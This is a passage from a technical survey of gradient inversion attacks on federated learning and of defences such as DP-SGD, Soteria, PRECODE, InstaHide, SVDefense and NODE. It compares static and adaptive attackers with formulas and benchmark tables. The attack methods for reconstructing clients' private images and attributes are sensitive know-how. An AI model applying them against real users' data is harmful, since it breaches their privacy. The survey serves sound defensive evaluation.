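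DP-SGD clips each example's gradient before averaging, which changes how much each example contributes. For example, a batch with gradients (3, 4) and (1, 0) has the average (2, 2). After clipping each gradient to length 1, the average is (0.8, 0.4), which points in a different direction, so comparing averages by cosine similarity doesn't fully undo the clipping. The attacker has to compute each dummy example's gradient separately and clip it before averaging. This requires knowing the clipping threshold $C$, which the length of the average no longer reveals, so a static attacker is at a real disadvantage.

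Attacks on fully connected layers can avoid this problem. In Bouros and Liavas' notation, input $h_i$ has a weight $\delta_{ij}$ at unit $j$, and clipping multiplies everything that example $i$ contributes by a single factor $c_i$. The usual division of the weight gradient by the bias gradient then gives

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i\,\delta_{ij}\,h_i}{\sum_i c_i\,\delta_{ij}}.$$

This is still a combination of the same inputs with weights that add up to one. In the two-input example from the start, the unclipped gradient mixed the inputs (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) in a ratio of four to one. With a bound of 0.25, only the first input's gradient is clipped, and the ratio becomes nine to five. The mixture moves from (0.28, 0.72, 0.42) to (0.34, 0.66, 0.36), which lies on the same line between the two inputs. An attacker who uses the gradients only to find this line, or its equivalent for larger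 batches, doesn't need to know that the client clipped anything.

### Averaging over simulated noise

Attackers commonly account for random noise with expectation over transformation, which means simulating the random defence many times on the dummy and using the average. Researchers first used this method against random defences in image classification, and it seems a natural adaptive attack on noisy gradients.

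With squared error, however, it changes nothing. Let $n'$ be simulated noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ entries. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{n'}\lVert g' + n' - \tilde g\rVert_2^2 = \lVert g' - \tilde g\rVert_2^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[n']\cdot(g'-\tilde g) + \mathbb{E}\lVert n'\rVert_2^2 = \lVert g' - \tilde g\rVert_2^2 + d\sigma^2.$$

The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero, and the last term is the same for every dummy. The averaged and ordinary objectives therefore have the same best dummy, so the adaptive attack gives the same result as the static one but takes more work.

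Luo and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion by a different route. They suppose that the attacker averages $k$ simulated draws and adds the result to the dummy's gradient. The client's noise and the leftover simulated noise then have a combined variance of

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k} = \frac{k+1}{k}\,\sigma^2,$$

so they argue that the method makes the attack worse. With one draw the variance doubles, and with 100 draws it rises by 1%. This describes an attacker who fixes the simulated noise once. If the attacker draws new noise at every step, the extra noise averages out over the search. Neither version improves on the static attack.

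For this reason, Luo and colleagues left noise out of their preliminary study of adaptive attacks, although they also tested their own defence against a more powerful adaptive attacker. The failure of this one technique shows only that an attacker who knows about the noise gains little by simulating it.

Averaging over simulated noise can help if the client processes the gradient further after adding noise. Suppose the client adds noise and releases only the signs. The average simulated sign of an entry $g'_k$ is $2\Phi(g'_k/\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This function is smooth and has a nonzero slope where the sign function is flat, so the optimiser can use it.

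### Using the noise level

Balunović and colleagues gained less than one decibel by choosing the right distance measure for the type of noise. Attackers can do better by using the noise level to decide which parts of the gradient to trust.

This helps attacks that divide one gradient entry by another. Dividing a weight gradient by a bias gradient of −0.40 still gives a usable result under some noise, but if the bias gradient is only 0.01, noise of 0.1 makes the result meaningless. Bouros and Liavas therefore weight each unit by the square of its bias gradient when they estimate the subspace that contains the inputs, and they call this weighting necessary under noise. It is close to the standard rule for combining measurements of unequal precision, since the variance of each ratio is roughly inversely proportional to the squared bias gradient.

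Noise also hides the batch size. In an undefended fully connected layer, the attacker can usually read the batch size from the rank of the weight gradient, which is the number of independent directions among its rows. Noise adds more directions, so the attacker has to guess. Bouros and Liavas found that guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. In tests without noise on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, one version of their attack had an LPIPS of 0.236 when it assumed a batch size of 12, 0.161 when it assumed the correct size and 0.034 when it assumed 32. For the last score, they counted only the best 16 of the 32 outputs, so the attacker would have to discard the bad ones by eye.

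A predictor trained on noisy gradients can learn which entries remain informative after noise is added. Suppose one gradient entry is always 0.001 for women and −0.001 for men, while another averages 0.1 for women and −0.1 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group. A static attacker who trains on clean gradients may rely on the first entry because it separates the groups perfectly. If the client adds noise with $\sigma = 0.05$, predictions from that entry are right only 51% of the time. An attacker who trains on noisy gradients learns to use the second entry and is right 92% of the time.

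In the earlier example with a single number, the two attackers did equally well under noise because neither could choose what to look at. Real gradients have many entries, so the attackers' results can differ even when the noise has mean zero. This may have contributed to Learning to Invert's success against noise.

### Combining rounds

A client that adds new noise in every round gives the attacker several noisy looks at the same data. Li and colleagues combine them with Bayes' rule. Let $\mathcal G = \{\tilde g_1, \dots, \tilde g_r\}$ be the gradients from $r$ rounds. For each possible value of the secret,

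$$\log P(a \mid \mathcal G) = \log P(\mathcal G \mid a) + \log P(a) - \log P(\mathcal G).$$

The attacker can't easily model all the gradients together, because the combined list is too long. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the gradients are independent of one another once $a$ is known:

$$\log P(\mathcal G \mid a) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r} \log P(\tilde g_i \mid a).$$

Bayes' rule for a single round gives $P(\tilde g_i \mid a) = P(a \mid \tilde g_i)\,P(\tilde g_i)/P(a)$. Substituting this and collecting the terms that don't depend on $a$ into a constant leaves

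$$\log P(a \mid \mathcal G) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r} \log P(a \mid \tilde g_i) - (r-1)\log P(a) + \text{const}.$$

Because the model's parameters change between rounds, the attacker trains a new predictor for each round, then picks the value of $a$ with the highest total. An adaptive attacker trains each of these predictors on defended gradients.

The subtracted term stops the attacker from counting the prior more than once. Suppose 68% of batches come from men and the predictor gives a 70% chance of "man" in each of three rounds. Multiplying the three probabilities and rescaling would give 93%, but each round added very little to the original 68%, so the correct formula gives 74%.

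The independence assumption holds for the noise, which the client draws separately each round, but not for the data, because the same batch produces the gradient in every round of the inference game. If that batch contains women whose records happen to look like those of most men, every predictor will make the same mistake, and the formula will count each repetition as new evidence. The attacker then becomes too confident, although the highest-scoring value may still be the right one.

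Without a defence, the method still worked well. On most of the five datasets, combining rounds beat the best single round. For property inference, the AUROC ranged from 0.83 on medical records to 0.999 on face photographs. Single rounds became less useful as training progressed and the gradients shrank. Combining rounds helped most when the batches were small. A static attacker can apply the formula too, so observing more rounds is an advantage separate from knowing the defence.

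### Generative models as priors

For reconstruction, the most effective response to noise has been a better prior. Generative gradient leakage uses a generative adversarial network, a model that turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into a realistic picture $G(z)$. The attacker minimises

$$\big\lVert \tilde g - T\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(G(z)), y)\big)\big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where $T$ imitates the defence and $R$ penalises values of $z$ that the generator would rarely receive. The attacker first reads the label $y$ from the released gradient. For ImageNet, the generator takes this label as an input as well. In the main experiments, the attacker searched with an evolutionary method, which tries many values of $z$ and keeps the promising ones, because ordinary gradient descent got stuck on ImageNet.

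Noise can distort the reconstruction in fewer ways when the attacker searches over the generator's input $z$ instead of over pixels. The generators in Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiments take 128 numbers as input, while a small CelebA picture has 3,072 pixel values. In a linear approximation, noise causes an error of about $\sigma\sqrt p$ in the fitted gradient when the attacker searches over $p$ numbers. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the error is about 5.5 for pixels and 1.1 for $z$.

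If the attacker has only two candidate pictures, whose gradients are a distance of 1 apart, the attacker will choose wrongly because of the noise less than once in a million attempts. The noise vector has a length of about 330 across ResNet-18's 11 million parameters, but almost all of it points in directions that don't help to tell the candidates apart.

Li, Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, without clipping, in the same setting as before.

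| Attack | CelebA PSNR | CelebA LPIPS | ImageNet PSNR | ImageNet LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1.88 | 0.820 | 1.29 | 0.935 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 3.12 | 0.826 | 5.11 | 0.868 |
| Generative gradient leakage | 11.08 | 0.191 | 5.71 | 0.592 |

The older attacks had four attempts each but produced nothing recognisable. Generative gradient leakage didn't recover the exact faces, but it correctly reproduced the hair style, hair colour, skin colour, head position and background colour.

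This gap comes from the generator and the search method, not from knowledge of the defence. For additive noise, $T$ leaves the dummy's gradient unchanged, so the attack minimises the same squared distance as the attack by Zhu and colleagues. The researchers plotted the matching error under noise and found that the noise had barely changed the shape of the error surface, as the calculation for averaged noise would suggest.

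It is hard to tell from the scores how much protection the noise gave. On CelebA, the attack reached about 11 decibels under noise, clipping and pruning, and 11.5 in a separate test of the same search method, apparently without a defence. The generator and the search therefore seem to limit reconstruction quality more than the defences do. Some of the realism also comes from the generator. Given the label "Bernese mountain dog", it would produce a convincing Bernese mountain dog without further information from the gradient, and in one example it left out a person who was in the original photograph.

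### Diffusion models on noisy gradients

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, start from a random image and repeat four steps:

1. The diffusion model predicts the clean picture behind the current noisy one.
2. The attacker computes the gradient which that clean picture would produce in the client's model.
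3. The attacker works out how to change the noisy picture so that this gradient moves closer to the released one.
4. The attacker takes a step that combines this change with the diffusion model's own denoising step.

The denoising keeps the picture realistic, while the gradient steers it towards the private image. The comparison uses Euclidean distance, which suits Gaussian noise.

The main test was an attack on single 256-by-256 CelebA faces through a small convolutional network, using a diffusion model trained on a different set of faces. The table gives the PSNR in decibels with no noise and with Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 ($\sigma = 0.1$).

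| Attack | No noise | $\sigma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 13.18 | 6.59 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 17.08 | 11.27 |
| Generative gradient leakage | 17.49 | 13.90 |
| Earlier attack with a fine-tuned diffusion model | 29.45 | 11.67 |
| Gradient-guided diffusion | 41.12 | 14.98 |

Without noise, the new attack outperformed generative gradient leakage by almost 24 decibels, but with noise its lead was only 1.1. Weaker noise offered much less protection. The new attack reached 28.0 decibels at $\sigma = 0.01$, compared with 9.0 at $\sigma = 0.32$.

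Even the lead of 1.1 decibels may be an overestimate. Under noise, the reconstruction improves at first and then gets worse as the search begins to fit the noise. Meng and colleagues report the intermediate picture that scores best against the original, but a real attacker can't identify that picture without the original. Knowing the defence might help here, because an attacker who knows $\sigma$ could try stopping when the squared distance between the two gradients falls to $d\sigma^2$, the amount that should come from the noise alone.

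Laplacian noise of the same variance gave nearly the same results, with 15.2 decibels at a variance of 0.01. The researchers conclude that the amount of noise matters and its type hardly does. But they used Euclidean distance in both cases, so an attack designed for Laplacian noise might do better.

The choice of client model mattered more than moderate noise. Against ResNet-18 with no defence, the attack reached 10.8 decibels, less than it achieved against the small network with $\sigma = 0.1$. Its success against noise on the small network therefore may not carry over to larger ones.

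*Is Diffusion Model Safe?* (2024) reports the same pattern for an earlier diffusion attack. Noise levels of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ failed to stop it, and clients needed more noise against it than against the attack by Zhu and colleagues. The best pictures again appeared partway through the process. *GUIDE* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model as a denoiser specialised for an existing gradient inversion attack.

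### DP-SGD and a better way to compress the gradient

In Li and colleagues' comparison of five defences, DP-SGD with a clipping bound of 2 and $\sigma = 0.1$ stopped both attackers. Averaging over the batch of 16 reduced the noise in each gradient entry to a standard deviation of 0.025. Both attackers shortened the gradient by max-pooling, which keeps the largest of every three neighbouring entries.

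Li and colleagues then let an attacker use principal component analysis instead. This method finds the 50 directions in which the shadow gradients vary most and describes each gradient by its position along them. The table shows how well each attacker inferred gender from the census data, where a blind guess is right about 68% of the time.

| Compression | Noise $\sigma$ | Nominal epsilon per step | AUROC | True positives at 1% false positives | Success rate | Advantage |
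|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 0.1 | 96.90 | 0.3004 | 0.0017 | 57.3% | 0.0001 |
| Principal components | 0.1 | 96.90 | 0.9825 | 0.7284 | 94.4% | 0.8239 |
| Principal components | 1.5 | 6.46 | 0.7010 | 0.0471 | 70.0% | 0.0598 |

Changing how the gradient was compressed raised the adversary's advantage from almost nothing to 0.82, with the same noise and the same knowledge of the defence. The client needed 15 times as much noise to bring the advantage back down to 0.06.

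Principal components work well here because they add up weak evidence from many entries. Suppose each of 400 entries shifts by 0.01 in one direction for women and in the other for men, and the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single entry identifies the gender correctly 54% of the time. Summing all 400 increases the shift to 4 but the noise's standard deviation only to 2, so the sum is right 98% of the time. If some entries shift the opposite way, a principal component can give them negative weights. Max-pooling mixes entries with opposite shifts and often keeps whichever one has the largest noise.

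The max-pooling attacker's AUROC of 0.30 (standard deviation 0.08 over five repetitions) is well below the 0.5 or so that random scores would give, so something in the noisy gradients was still related to gender. Reversing this attacker's scores would give 0.70, which matches what the principal components achieved against 15 times as much noise. However, a real attacker might not know to reverse the scores, because the predictor could look normal on shadow data.

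The epsilon values are nominal too. Li and colleagues calculate them from the clipping bound $C$ and a small failure probability $\delta = 10^{-5}$:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

The classical proof of this formula covers only epsilon below 1, so the values 96.90 and 6.46 can be used to label the two noise levels but are not proven guarantees.

The experiment doesn't show whether the successful attacker needed to know about the noise, because Li and colleagues report no static attacker who used principal components. Such an attacker might have done nearly as well. Independent noise of equal strength in every entry adds the same variance in every direction,

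$$\operatorname{Cov}(g+n) = \operatorname{Cov}(g) + \sigma^2 I,$$

so clean and noisy gradients have the same principal components. Clipping could change them somewhat, and a predictor trained on clean gradients might still rely on components that the noise drowns out.

When the defense is noise, static and adaptive attackers often perform similarly, and the quality of the attack matters more than whether it is adaptive. A developer who tested DP-SGD with only the max-pooling attack would have used an adaptive adversary, as advised, and still missed most of the leak.

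Defending against the stronger attack also harms the model's performance more. In Li and colleagues' comparison of privacy and accuracy, DP-SGD already made the model worse at noise levels of 0.1 or less, far below the 1.5 that stopped this attack.

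## Defences that change the network, the input or one layer

Noise strong enough to stop a good attack also harms the model, so many researchers have looked for defences that do less damage. Some alter one layer's gradient, while others add randomness inside the network or disguise the images before training. Most looked strong against existing attacks but failed once an attacker took their design into account.

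### Soteria

Soteria tries to spoil the leak from a fully connected layer by changing a few of the features that the layer receives. The client solves

$$\max_{r'} \;\lVert X - X' \rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert r - r' \rVert_0 \le q,$$

where $r$ holds the true features, $r'$ differs from it in at most $q$ places, and $X'$ is the image an attacker would reconstruct from $r'$ instead of the true image $X$. The client uses $r'$ only to compute the gradient of one layer and sends the other layers' gradients unchanged. Soteria's designers found that it withstood the attacks of Zhu and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues.

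Balunović and colleagues defeated Soteria by leaving the defended layer's gradients out of the comparison and matching those of the other layers. Their network had two convolutional and three fully connected layers, and Soteria protected the largest, which held about 80% of the weights. Early in training, the attack still recovered CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly. An attacker who doesn't know which layer is defended can try each in turn. The attack would weaken if one layer held nearly all of a network's parameters, which they consider uncommon.

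Soteria is also slow. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, measured 9,349 seconds per training epoch on CIFAR-10 with Soteria and 84 seconds without a defence.

### PRECODE

PRECODE inserts a random step into the network itself, normally just before the output layer. One added layer turns the features into a list of means $\mu$ and standard deviations $s$. The client then draws

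$$b = \mu + s \odot u, \qquad u \sim \mathcal N(0, I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and another added layer turns $b$ back into features for the classifier.

*Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2022), a later paper by PRECODE's designers, studies why ordinary gradient matching fails against PRECODE. It finds that much of the failure comes from the attacker's own copy of the network, which draws a new $u$ at every step. The same dummy image therefore gives a different gradient each time, and the optimiser has no steady direction to follow. The gradients vary most in the layers after the draw, where they are also large enough to dominate the comparison.

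Balunović and colleagues attacked PRECODE on a network made only of fully connected layers and recovered the images without an optimiser. PRECODE's designers had reported that images couldn't be recovered from this type of network. The random step comes late in the network, so the first layer's gradient is still an exact multiple of the image, and the usual division recovers it. The PSNR was above 150 decibels in every experiment, which is perfect for practical purposes.

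Scheliga and colleagues respond that developers can remove the bias weights, which leaves the attacker no bias gradient to divide by. For a single image, however, the server can still recover the input's proportions from the weight gradient. In the running example, that gradient (−0.08, −0.32, −0.20) is the input (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) times −0.4. A server that doesn't know the −0.4 gets the picture with the wrong contrast.

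Scheliga and colleagues also developed their own attack that can disable PRECODE. It ignores the gradients of the layers PRECODE adds and of all later layers, and matches only the gradients of earlier layers. To counter this attack, they combine PRECODE with perturbing the gradients of selected layers, which brings back some of the noise that PRECODE was meant to avoid.

Luo and colleagues instead treat the random draw as one more unknown:

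$$\min_{x',\,u'} \; D\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x', u'), y'),\; \tilde g\big),$$

where $D$ is the distance between gradients. The attacker starts with a random $u'$ and improves it together with the dummy image, instead of drawing a new one at each step. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, this recovered images with almost no error. The ordinary attack on the same network without PRECODE reached only 23.9 decibels, so adding PRECODE made the images easier to recover. A possible reason is that the added layers are fully connected and therefore leak the features they receive.

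### Dropout

Developers use dropout, which randomly switches off units, mainly to stop a model from memorising its training data. Dropout also disrupts gradient matching, because the attacker's copy of the network switches off different units from the client's.

Luo and colleagues cite a separate study in which PRECODE's designers showed that an attacker can undo much of this protection by modelling the randomness during the search. Feng and colleagues took the same approach with language models.

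With a single example, the attacker can read part of the pattern of units that are off directly from the gradients. A unit that is off passes nothing on, so the gradients of all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero. The same is true of a ReLU unit that outputs zero, but confusing the two does little harm to the attack because neither contributes to the gradient. In a batch, each example has its own pattern, and few units are off for all of them.

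### Transformation search

Automatic Transformation Search (ATS) changes the training images rather than the gradient. It searches for sequences of about three to six standard image transformations, such as rotations and colour changes, and scores each sequence by how well the trained network resists reconstruction and how accurate it remains. The client then trains on the transformed images. ATS's designers tested it against the same two attacks that Soteria's designers used, again with good results.

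Balunović and colleagues broke ATS by running one of those two attacks, that of Geiping and colleagues, earlier in training, without adapting it to the defence. They recovered high-quality images in the first 10 to 20 steps, but could no longer do so reliably by step 50. They explain that gradients from a nearly untrained network are easy to invert whatever the input, and that ATS helps only once training has changed the gradients.

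A static attacker could have exploited this failure too, since it depends little on knowing the defence and a server receives the early gradients anyway. The clients at risk are those the server happens to select in the first few rounds. Soteria also leaked most at the start of training, so Balunović and colleagues recommend testing defences throughout training.

### InstaHide

InstaHide, which Huang and colleagues combined with pruning in their 2021 tests, disguises images much more heavily. The client mixes a private image with several others and then flips the sign of each pixel at random:

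$$\tilde x = s \odot (\lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}.$$

The weights $\lambda$ add up to one, and the client makes a new mixture each time it uses an image. The result looks like coloured static to someone who doesn't know the method.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues broke InstaHide in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2021). Their attack begins by taking the absolute value of every pixel, which cancels the random flips:

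$$\lvert \tilde x \rvert = \lvert \lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k \rvert.$$

If two mixed pixels are 0.3 and −0.2 and the client flips the sign of the first, the attacker sees −0.3 and −0.2. Taking absolute values gives 0.3 and 0.2, which loses only the original signs. Each private image also appears in many mixtures, so the attackers trained a network to recognise mixtures that share a private image, grouped them, and solved for the image that best fit each group. This broke a public challenge that InstaHide's designers had set.

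That attack starts from the encoded images. A server in federated learning receives only gradients, so it would first have to reconstruct the encodings, and any errors would carry over into the attack. InstaHide may therefore protect clients better in federated learning than the attack suggests, but the extra protection comes from the difficulty of inverting gradients, not from the encoding.

### CENSOR

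CENSOR replaces the gradient with an update perpendicular to it. Zhang and colleagues reason that such an update can't resemble the original. A model with millions of parameters has millions of perpendicular directions, so the client samples several and sends the one that reduces the loss most. In their threat model, Zhang and colleagues list what the attacker knows, including the model's architecture, public data and pretrained image generators, but they don't say whether the attacker knows about the defence.

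Ren and Zhang give a reason why this can't work well as a training method. If the loss $L$ is convex and the update $v$ is perpendicular to the gradient, then

$$L(\theta - \eta v) \;\ge\; L(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta)\cdot v \;=\; L(\theta),$$

so no step size $\eta$ can lower the loss. Deep networks aren't convex, which leaves some room for improvement. However, Ren and Zhang also report an error in CENSOR's defence function that gave its updates a positive cosine similarity with the true gradient. After they corrected it, training sometimes failed.

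In Luo and colleagues' experiments, leaving CENSOR on throughout training reduced final accuracy by 8% to 18%, depending on the task. It therefore runs only in the first few epochs, and an attacker can wait until they are over.

### The same attack with and without adaptation

Luo and colleagues presented the clearest comparison of these defences at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026. They applied each defence to gradients from MNIST digits, using the settings its designers had recommended. They then attacked the gradients with an ordinary attack, and again with the same attack plus one change specific to each defence. For most defences, the ordinary attack was Geiping and colleagues' method.

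The test included three further defences:

- **Dual gradient pruning** deletes the largest entries as well as the smallest, because the largest reveal the label. Here it removed the top 5% and the bottom 75%.
- **Learning-rate perturbation** multiplies each client's update by a secret random rate. Cosine similarity ignores that factor, so Luo and colleagues used Zhu and colleagues' attack for this defence.
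- **Mixed quantisation** rounds the gradient and conceals the range of values that the rounded numbers stand for.

The table gives the PSNR in decibels, where higher values mean more leakage.

| Defence | Change to the attack | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CENSOR | Wait for the unprotected epochs | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| PRECODE | Optimise the random vector too | 3.6 | 57.4 |
| Pruning, 90% | Delete the same entries from the dummy's gradient | 12.9 | 36.1 |
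| Soteria | Delete the same entries from the dummy's gradient | 10.8 | 38.7 |
| Dual gradient pruning | Delete the same entries from the dummy's gradient | 9.7 | 35.6 |
| Learning-rate perturbation | Optimise the learning rate too | 12.9 | 31.2 |
| Mixed quantisation | Optimise the range too | 4.3 | 45.7 |

A black image would score about 9.5 decibels on MNIST, and several of the static attacks did no better. Adapting the attack to pruning reduced the mean squared error by a factor of about 200.

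Balunović and colleagues had found a much smaller gain from accounting for pruning, 3 to 4 decibels, but their clients also added noise, which limited both attackers. With pruning alone, the surviving entries are exact, and an attacker who ignores the deleted ones can match them perfectly. This is also true of dual pruning, which deletes the smallest and largest entries. In the running example it leaves (0, −0.32, −0.20, 0), and the remaining two entries are still in the same ratio as the second and third inputs, 0.8 to 0.5.

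The figure for CENSOR has a different meaning because the adaptive attack targets gradients from the unprotected epochs. The figure measures how much those epochs leak, and an attack in the protected epochs might still fail.

Luo and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, so they had a reason to make the others look weak. But their changes to the attack are simple, and two of the largest gaps are for Soteria and PRECODE, which Balunović and colleagues had already broken by different methods.

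### SVDefense

From these failures, Luo and colleagues concluded that a defence should alter every entry of the gradient and do so irreversibly. Their own proposal, SVDefense, uses truncated singular value decomposition. This method writes a layer's gradient matrix $G$ as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength,

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots,$$

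and keeps only the strongest. The client keeps just enough of them for their share of the total $\sum_i \sigma_i^2$ to exceed a threshold $T$.

Each client calculates its own threshold for each layer:

$$T = 1 - e^{-\beta H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

With the default $\beta = 0.3$, a client whose gradient has ten equally strong patterns gets a threshold of 0.50 and keeps five. If one pattern accounts for 90% of the total and nine others share the rest equally, the threshold is 0.15 and the client keeps only the strongest pattern. Luo and colleagues chose this rule because clients whose data came mostly from a few classes had gradients with fewer strong patterns and were easier to attack.

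Two further steps protect the model's accuracy. Before the decomposition, the client gives more weight to output channels with large gradients, so that truncation damages them less. When the server averages the updates, it gives more weight to clients with a higher $H$, whose data is probably more balanced.

Truncation does not protect a fully connected layer's gradient when it comes from a single image. As in the linear-layer leak, every row of that gradient is a multiple of the same input. If one unit's weight gradient is (−0.08, −0.32, −0.20), another's might be (0.04, 0.16, 0.10). The client always keeps the strongest pattern, and this matrix has only one, so truncation removes nothing. In ResNet-18, whose only fully connected layer comes last, this exposes the extracted features. In a network that begins with a fully connected layer, it would expose the image itself, except perhaps for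 its contrast.

An attacker could also adapt gradient matching to SVDefense much as Luo and colleagues adapted it to pruning. The released matrix $\tilde G$ reveals which patterns the client kept. If $U$ and $V$ hold the corresponding vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$, the attacker can reduce the dummy's gradient $G'$ to the same patterns before comparing:

$$\min_{x'} \;\lVert UU^\top G'\, VV^\top - \tilde G \rVert_2^2.$$

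The true input then fits exactly. The channel weights don't prevent this, because the client sends them to the server. Other inputs may fit exactly too, so the attack's value would depend on how many patterns remain.

Luo and colleagues report only one adaptive attack on SVDefense, a version of Learning to Invert that trains a network on gradients that have passed through the defence. The table gives the PSNR of this attack and of ordinary gradient matching on CIFAR-10. It also includes two other defences: Outpost, which combines noise with pruning, and pFGD, which removes low-frequency components from the gradient.

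| Defence | Gradient matching | Trained inverter |
|---|---|---|
| SVDefense | 12.53 | 14.34 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.83 | 15.90 |
| pFGD | 12.93 | 17.64 |
| Laplacian noise | 13.11 | 15.56 |
| Outpost | 18.04 | 17.15 |

The 0.3-decibel difference between SVDefense and Gaussian noise under gradient matching means little. A plain image of the average colour would score about 12.2 decibels, so the attack had practically failed against both. The trained inverter separates the defences better. Its mean squared error was 0.047 against SVDefense and 0.029 against Gaussian noise, compared with about 0.06 for the plain image. pFGD did as well as Gaussian noise under gradient matching but came last against the trained inverter.

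The noise level was 0.03 in the gradient-matching test and 0.1 in the other, so the two columns don't show how much adaptation helped against noise. They also leave out model accuracy, where SVDefense had its clearest advantage. In recognising spoken commands, accuracy was 78.0% without a defence, 79.9% with SVDefense and 53.5% with Gaussian noise of 0.03. A client could presumably match SVDefense's privacy by adding more noise, but the model would then be even less accurate.

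### Testing in late 2026

Two defence papers from November 2026 rely on static attacks. Ren and Zhang propose NODE, which adds noise at right angles to the gradient and scales it so that the released gradient has a fixed cosine similarity $\alpha$ with the true one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient, but it shrinks as the gradient does, so it interferes less late in training.

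Ren and Zhang tested NODE against five attacks, including a diffusion-model attack and CI-Net, which fits an oversized image-generating network to the gradient. On CIFAR-10, CI-Net's reconstructions had a structural similarity of 0.99 without a defence and 0.08 with NODE at $\alpha = 0.1$, while the model's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.3%. These attacks are strong, and Ren and Zhang mention that many defences struggle against adaptive attacks, but they describe no attack that takes NODE into account. Their comparison with older defences also uses attacks that don't take those defences into account. In that comparison, 90% pruning appears to work very well against Geiping and colleagues' attack, with a similarity of 0.04. But in Luo and colleagues' test on MNIST, the same attack recovered digits at 36 decibels once it accounted for 90% pruning.

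Ren and Zhang's definition of safety also assumes a static attacker. It requires

$$\min_{x' \in G_\theta^{-1}(\tilde g)} \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \ge \ell_1,$$

where $G_\theta^{-1}(\tilde g)$ is the set of inputs that would produce the released gradient if there were no defence. They prove that $\ell_1$ grows with the distance between the released and true gradients. A client could therefore make the guaranteed $\ell_1$ very large by multiplying every gradient by 100, and training would still work with a smaller learning rate. A server that knew about this would divide by 100.

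NODE reveals the exact length of the true gradient to a server that knows $\alpha$, because the released gradient is always $1/\alpha$ times as long. This contradicts Ren and Zhang's theorem that NODE gives the same formal guarantee as DP-SGD, because differential privacy doesn't allow anyone to distinguish two datasets with certainty from the output.

A server with a list of candidate images could compute each candidate's gradient and look for the one that matches, an attack that Zhang and colleagues describe in their paper on CENSOR. If the update comes from a single image, the right candidate's gradient has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.1 with NODE's released gradient. A candidate whose gradient has a similarity of 0.9 with the true one scores about 0.09, and in a model with 11 million parameters the noise changes that score by only about 0.0001. The server can therefore pick out the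 right image, even if it couldn't have reconstructed it without the list.

The other paper, *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), describes HyperFL++, a defence that keeps more of the model secret. Each client has a private list of 128 numbers, and a second network, the hypernetwork, turns this list into the weights of the client's feature extractor. Clients share only the hypernetwork's parameters and keep their lists and final classifiers private.

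The researchers attacked 50 images from each of two datasets with Geiping and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, the PSNR was 16.2 decibels for ordinary federated learning and 8.3 for HyperFL++. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows the design. They argue that such an attacker would have to recover the private list as well as the image, and conclude that this is infeasible because the server never sees the classifier.

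The argument overlooks the linear-layer leak. The hypernetwork's last layer is fully connected, and its outputs are the feature extractor's weights $w$. If $h$ is the input to that layer, its gradient after one training step is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\, h^\top.$$

Every column is a multiple of $\partial \ell/\partial w$, the gradient that the design is supposed to hide. HyperFL++ compresses this layer to save bandwidth, so the server sees only part of the information, but its uncompressed predecessor, HyperFL, would reveal the hidden gradient up to scale. The secret classifier affects that gradient only through one vector per image, and an attacker could try to optimise this vector together with the dummy image, as Luo and colleagues did with PRECODE's random draw. Guo and colleagues didn't run this kind of attack, so their experiments don't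 show whether HyperFL++ would resist it.

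## Differential privacy, which assumes the attacker knows the mechanism

A developer who relies on one of these defences has to hope that nobody finds an adaptive attack that defeats it. Differential privacy instead offers a proof that covers all attacks, including those by people who know exactly how the defence works.

### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. Let $M(D)$ be everything the client releases when its dataset is $D$, so that $M$ now includes computing the gradients as well as clipping them and adding noise. $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

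$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

When $\delta$ is zero, no output can be more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely with one dataset as with its neighbour. That factor is 1.1 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.7 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 2,981 for $\varepsilon = 8$. A nonzero $\delta$, often $10^{-5}$, allows for a small probability of failure.

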